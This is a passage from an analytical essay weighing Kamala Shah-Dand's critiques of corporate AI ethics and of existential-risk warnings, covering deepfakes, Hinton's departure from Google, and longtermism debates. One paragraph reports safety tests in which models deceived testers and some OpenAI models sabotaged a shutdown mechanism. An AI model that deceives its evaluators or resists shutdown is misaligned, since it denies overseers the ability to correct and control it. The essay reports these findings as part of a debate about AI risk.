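The ethics staff had little authority, so they relied on persuasion. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams "make a better product", which is close to Shah-Dand's own approach. Another left his company because he expected he would have to become a whistleblower and saw no protection for himself. Interviewees said the pressure was often worst for people from marginalised groups. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

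All this supports Shah-Dand's view that public commitments often fail to change products. But Ali and colleagues reject the "overly simplistic" idea that the whole effort is ethics washing. Most product teams were friendly, and the ethics staff sometimes got changes made, especially when they joined a project early. The study is small, and many of the more than 150 people contacted declined, some because of confidentiality agreements, so it can't show how common success or failure is.

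Elettra Bietti's essay *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, which Carnegie Council recommends, coined the term "ethics bashing" for the opposite mistake, dismissing ethics itself because companies misuse it. Dismissing corporate ethics teams for that reason would lose real gains. Gebru was working at Microsoft when she co-wrote *Gender Shades*, which criticised Microsoft's software. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* has four authors, one of whom worked at Google Research. Brookings argues that companies generally disregard outside criticism, so teams with access to internal data and senior executives are especially valuable, although Gebru's dismissal showed how insecure they are.

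Gebru does not want companies to stop doing ethics research. She told MIT Technology Review that the research becomes dangerous when it is a "fig leaf", Mitchell's term for work that covers up a problem without changing anything. She proposed legal protection for whistleblowers, outside oversight, and more independent funding, so that researchers don't have to choose between corporations and the US military's research agency. Biddle and colleagues likewise expect ethics offices to gain power when regulators, customers or employees who are hard to replace put pressure on the company.

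### Shah-Dand's own clients and sponsors

Shah-Dand accepts corporate ethics work and earns money from it. When the podcast's host mentioned that Schneider Electric had its own AI rules and a responsible AI committee, she replied, "Amazing. See, that is the right approach." She added that companies should base such rules on accepted laws and codes. But she did not ask whether the committee could stop a product, which would show whether it was powerful or symbolic.

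Her proposed standard also matches what Lighthouse3 sells. The firm tests AI products for clients and trains their staff, and in 2024 it was building a product to compare the performance of different models. This gives her a commercial reason to recommend more testing, as well as practical knowledge of how accurate vendors' claims are.

WAIE depends on some of the money she distrusts. Microsoft is a sponsor, and people from Microsoft and Google have spoken at WAIE's events. Women in AI Ethics (2021) also thanked the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network for supporting its December 2021 summit, although its later report dates its first foundation support to 2022. There is no sign that any sponsor has influenced the list or softened her essays. But she herself argues that money can shape a field without anyone giving orders, and WAIE's five-year report lists its sponsors but not how much each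 one paid.

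## Present-day harms against existential risk

In September 2023 Shah-Dand spoke about responsible AI on a panel at the Toronto International Film Festival. In the title of her essay about it for Women in AI Ethics, she calls "which humans matter?" the key issue in responsible AI. That question helps explain her view of risk. Present-day harms from AI, such as wrongful decisions, deepfakes and loss of privacy, fall more heavily on some groups than on others, whereas extinction would affect everyone. Someone who starts by asking which humans matter will probably focus first on the harms that are unequally distributed.

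### Deepfakes

Deepfakes were the harm at the top of her agenda in March 2024. WAIE invited Yvette Clarke, a member of Congress from New York, to discuss them at the Brooklyn Public Library on the 26th. The unsigned notice for the event, Brooklyn Paper's *Disinformation, Deepfakes, and other AI-Generated Threats to Women and Democracy* (2024), cites a 2019 report that non-consensual pornography made up 96% of all deepfakes. It adds that generative AI had made convincing fakes easier to produce in an election year, as social media companies were cutting their moderation teams.

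The 96% figure comes from Deeptrace, a security firm that counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019. It is a share of videos, so it doesn't show how many women the makers targeted, and it predates the image generators that let anyone produce a fake in seconds. But it shows that the main early use of the technology was sexual abuse, while much of the public worry was about faked speeches by politicians.

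A single fake image can also be both sexual abuse and an attack on democracy. Elect Her's *Women politics and AI* recounts that a fake pornographic picture of a woman standing in Galway West circulated on WhatsApp during Ireland's 2024 general election. In March 2024, before the election, Shah-Dand wrote in Women in AI Ethics' *Fighting for OUR right to be heard* that female politicians face more gender-based violence than their male colleagues, online and offline, and that many leave office or never run because of it.

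Clarke's remedy was a bill she had introduced with a colleague the previous September. According to the Office of Congresswoman Yvette D. Clarke (2023), it would require creators to put a digital watermark on deepfakes and make it a crime not to identify malicious ones. A watermark could help a voter who might otherwise believe a faked speech. It would help a woman in a pornographic fake much less, because the people sharing it may already know it is fake. The event notice also mentioned giving victims a way to seek redress, which fits her case better.

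Nunes (2024), in *Taylor Swift’s AI porn deepfakes have prompted a wave of proposals*, wrote that no U.S. federal law banned making or distributing deepfake pornography, although at least ten states had passed laws on deepfakes. In 2025, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request.

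Protesters interrupted the event, so the discussion with Clarke never took place. In her statement afterwards, Shah-Dand asked people not to argue over "whose oppression matters more". She was writing about political struggles, not AI risk. A year earlier, she had been much less conciliatory towards people who ranked the dangers of AI differently from her.

### The essay on Geoffrey Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early research on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, and worked at Google for a decade. When he left in May 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reported that he regretted his life's work because it was hard to stop bad actors from misusing it. In *Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns AI becoming increasingly dangerous*, The Logic quotes him explaining that he wanted to discuss the dangers "without considering how it impacts Google".

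Women in AI Ethics (WAIE) published Shah-Dand's reply, *Changing the things we cannot accept*, within days. The piece is unsigned, but its author describes WAIE as an initiative she has mostly funded herself since 2018. She dismisses the fears of technology billionaires as "manufactured angst over imagined existential risks of the future". She gives four reasons: the billionaires keep investing in AI, fear sells their products, their vocabulary shifts blame onto machines, and the press rewards them for warnings it ignored when they came from women.

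She was right about the investment. Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and he announced his own AI company that July. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and all three companies then built more powerful models. An interviewer for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, later said similarly that people in AI circles talk about threats to all of humanity, have no real solution, and build the technology anyway.

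It doesn't follow that their concern is "feigned", as Shah-Dand says. People can believe a technology is dangerous and still build it, out of ambition or because they expect a rival to be less careful. Hinton consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't. Shah-Dand is right to call this a convenient rationalisation, since it could excuse almost anything. But people need an excuse only if they think they might be doing wrong, so Hinton's excuse is no evidence that his worry is fake.

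If a company stopped training its most capable models after a safety scare, that would be better evidence of sincerity than any public statement. The company would be giving up valuable research, and one that was only pretending to worry would have little reason to do that. Still, fear of lawsuits or bad publicity could also explain the decision.

Her second reason, that fear is good marketing, rests on a comparison with guns. Frightened people buy guns because they expect a gun to protect them, but fear of AI gives them no such reason to subscribe to a chatbot. The comparison works better for investors and governments. Investors may conclude that a product powerful enough to end the world will also make a lot of money, and governments may fund a domestic company for fear that a hostile country will develop such a product first.

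More recent evidence suggests that warnings of doom have limited marketing value. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, a summary of the same 80,000 Hours interview, describes "doomer" as the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, where start-ups seek attention by promising to automate all human labour. In *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy says that public talk of extinction died away as people began using AI for work, school and children's parties. Companies could evidently attract customers without such talk, though the headlines of 2023 may have helped them at the time.

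Shah-Dand's third reason is that terms such as "sentience" and "singularity" shift responsibility from wealthy creators to their machines. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences, and the singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow. Air Canada tried something similar when a customer sued it over wrong information from its chatbot. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the idea in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

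But sentience and extinction are different subjects. A system could be dangerous without feeling anything, as a virus is, and a sentient one could be harmless. Many people who warn of extinction also want to hold developers more responsible, through licensing, liability or a ban on building the most powerful systems. An executive could use talk of runaway machines to escape blame for a biased product, but such talk also gives regulators a reason to watch the executive more closely.

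The fourth reason, where the essay is strongest, is about whose warnings get heard. Shah-Dand quotes Safiya Noble, who said that others had warned about Google and AI without collecting $44 million, the price Google paid for Hinton's company in 2013. Google had forced out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, whereas Hinton left on good terms. IET, the engineering institution's magazine, noted his view that Google had "acted very responsibly" and said that his exit was unlike theirs.

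Hinton was already one of the most famous scientists in his field, which explains some of the difference in coverage. He was also giving a different warning. Gebru and her co-authors had written about the bias, environmental impact and misleading fluency of language models, while Hinton had come to fear machines more intelligent than people. When CNN asked him that week about the women who had spoken up earlier, he said their concerns were less existentially serious than machines taking over. Yet one of the first dangers he raised with the New York Times was a flood of fake photos, videos and text that would leave people unable to tell what was true. Women in AI ethics had been warning about that for years, so Shah-Dand's complaint about credit is fair on this point.

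### Motive and truth

Even if all four reasons were sound, they would show only that some people have bad motives for talking about extinction. That is a good reason to check their claims, but not to reject them. A locksmith who warns of burglars wants to sell locks, but there may still be burglars.

Some of the people who warn of existential risk also have nothing to sell. Hinton no longer works for an AI company, and *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes his campaign since then to persuade governments, companies and citizens of the danger. Nate Soares, whom the centre interviewed for its piece on the fading apocalypse, runs a non-profit that wants an end to the race to build smarter machines. Not all of them are wealthy men. Victoria Krakovna, whom Shah-Dand had put on her first list of a hundred women, co-founded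 the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter calling for a pause.

To show that the risk is "imagined", Shah-Dand would need an argument about AI itself. She could argue that machines will not become capable enough to threaten humanity, that developers will be able to control them if they do, or that humanity could recover from a loss of control. She makes none of these arguments in the essay. Other sceptics do offer arguments of this kind. The philosopher David Thorstad, for example, argues in the Bio(un)ethical podcast interview *#18 David Thorstad* that people overestimate existential risks.

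Safety tests bear on whether people can control AI. Researchers have caught models deceiving their testers, and in tests that the non-profit Palisade Research published in 2025, some of OpenAI's models sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut them down. Extinction would require a far more capable system and failures outside the laboratory, but these results make the word "imagined" harder to defend in 2026 than it was in 2023.

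### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Shah-Dand, borrowing from the writer Maria Farrell, describes the billionaires' warnings as part of a plan "to distract a ratings-hungry media and influence a credulous public". It is hard to test whether anyone planned this, but easier to test the warnings' effect on the public.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, a 2025 paper in PNAS by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms, such as bias, or about its benefits. All were then asked how worried they were about different risks. The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms. Participants were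 more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, which holds that people have a fixed amount of worry and that worrying about extinction leaves less for other harms. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, so they could not pick a convenient result afterwards. But reading a few headlines in a survey is different from living through months of coverage. Survey respondents can also express concern about both kinds of risk without giving anything up, whereas editors have limited space and legislatures have limited time. The experiments did not measure what editors, legislators or funders do, and these are the people Shah-Dand mainly complains about.

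Nunes cites a count of 407 AI bills in American states by early February 2024, up from 67 a year earlier, and says that nearly half of the legislation dealt with deepfakes. Hinton's departure, the open letter and the statement on extinction all came during those twelve months. If the warnings were drawing legislators' attention away from present-day harms, it is odd that so many bills addressed one of those harms. Perhaps there would have been even more without the warnings, or perhaps general alarm about AI helped produce the deepfake bills. The count is consistent with both possibilities, and most bills never become law.

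Competition for money is harder still to assess, because a grant for research on extinction takes money from work on bias only if the donor would otherwise have funded that work. A foundation with a fixed AI budget might well have done so, but a donor who came to AI through worry about pandemics and asteroids probably would not have.

The distraction claim also has a moral version, which no survey could refute. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a member of WAIE's hall of fame. She argues that waiting for an existential threat implies that harms to marginalised people don't count "until they matter for that most privileged person in the world". This is close to Shah-Dand's question about which humans matter. It is a strong objection to postponing action on present-day harms, but it does not apply to someone who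 wants to act on both those harms and the risk of extinction, which also threatens the people Whittaker is defending.

### Effective altruism and longtermism

Many critics trace the interest in extinction to effective altruism and longtermism. Shah-Dand names neither in the Hinton essay, the founder's letter or her statement on the Clarke event. Her closest remark is in the statement, where she says that WAIE, unlike many organisations in the field, is not "a tech billionaire's pet project". That might refer to groups funded by effective altruists or equally to others, so the criticisms that follow are not hers.

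Some criticism of effective altruism and longtermism concerns their origins and money. Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, describes how a modest Oxford project to relieve poverty and the suffering of farm animals grew into a network directing more than $400 million a year, with longtermism as its offshoot. In *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy* (2026), Crary revises this history, arguing that effective altruism itself emerged from earlier discussions about controlling superhuman AI. Gleiberman, in *Effective Altruism*, calls the movement a Trojan horse for transhumanism, the project of using technology to take people beyond their natural limits.

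These histories are relevant to the question of who sets the agenda, which also concerns Shah-Dand. They have the same weakness as her argument about Hinton, because an idea with rich backers and odd origins can still be correct.

Critics also object to the reasoning behind prioritizing existential risk. If 100 trillion people could live in the future, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 100 million lives on average, more than almost any charity could hope to save today. 34th Street (2026), a student magazine at the University of Pennsylvania, quotes a philosopher's summary that global poverty becomes "a rounding error" by comparison. Critics think a method that produces this result is flawed.

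Thorstad suggests in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that the people who think the danger of extinction is greatest have no special claim to astronomical benefits from reducing it, because they must also expect humanity to die out soon even if this century's risk is reduced. If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries on average, and halving the risk for this century alone raises the average to four and a half. If the risk is 2% in every century, halving it for this century raises the average from 49 centuries to 49.5. The gain is half a century in both cases, which is valuable but far less than trillions of lives.

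Longtermists such as Toby Ord reply that the danger is temporary. If humanity survives this century and the risk then falls to 0.01% per century, humanity can expect to last about 10,000 more centuries. Halving a 20% risk this century would then add about 1,000 centuries to its expected future. Much of the dispute depends on whether the risk will fall that far and stay low, and nobody has good evidence about that.

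Effective altruists can also point to their record, since 34th Street credits longtermists with identifying biosecurity as a major risk by 2014, years before COVID-19. They can also make their case without counting future generations. A 1% chance that AI kills everyone now alive would mean 80 million deaths on average, a priority on almost any moral view. The weak point is the 1%, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. But this version of the argument doesn't imply that poverty is negligible, and critics of longtermism have to answer it separately.

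### Refusing to choose

Some organisations that work on present-day harms reject both dismissing long-term risk and fixating on it. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) says the group takes long-term risks seriously but objects when superintelligence dominates a debate about models that already need governing. The group shares longtermism's interest in the future and effective altruism's interest in evidence, but finds both schools weak on the social and political effects of AI. This position is more defensible than the one in the Hinton essay because it doesn't depend on the risk being imaginary or on anyone being insincere.

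Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher, in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), recommend separating the assessment of a particular risk from the politics of risk. Shah-Dand's essay combines the two. Many of its observations about money, fame and gender are accurate, but they concern politics. When she calls existential risk "imagined", she is assessing the risk itself, and she supports that assessment only with her observations about politics.

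Critics still make the political complaint, and they can do so without denying that AI could cause a catastrophe. Kim (2026), in *AI’s Anti-Woman Problem*, asks policymakers who are getting serious about AI safety not to neglect bias against women. Athreya (2026), in *Put Women at the Center of Global AI Governance*, compares the industry to a Wild West run by men chasing jackpots.

The same rules would often address both concerns. A duty to report serious incidents would cover a model that escapes its restrictions and a hiring system that rejects disabled applicants, and pre-release tests could check for both kinds of fault. The two concerns compete when resources are fixed, such as when a regulator has to decide what its ten inspectors will examine.

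People concerned with present-day harms sometimes agree with those concerned with existential risk. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, outside researchers can check it for bias without asking permission. But nobody can recall the weights if the model later proves dangerous, so people who fear a catastrophe often oppose publication. A campaigner against deepfakes may oppose it too, because it lets anyone remove the safeguards against pornographic fakes.
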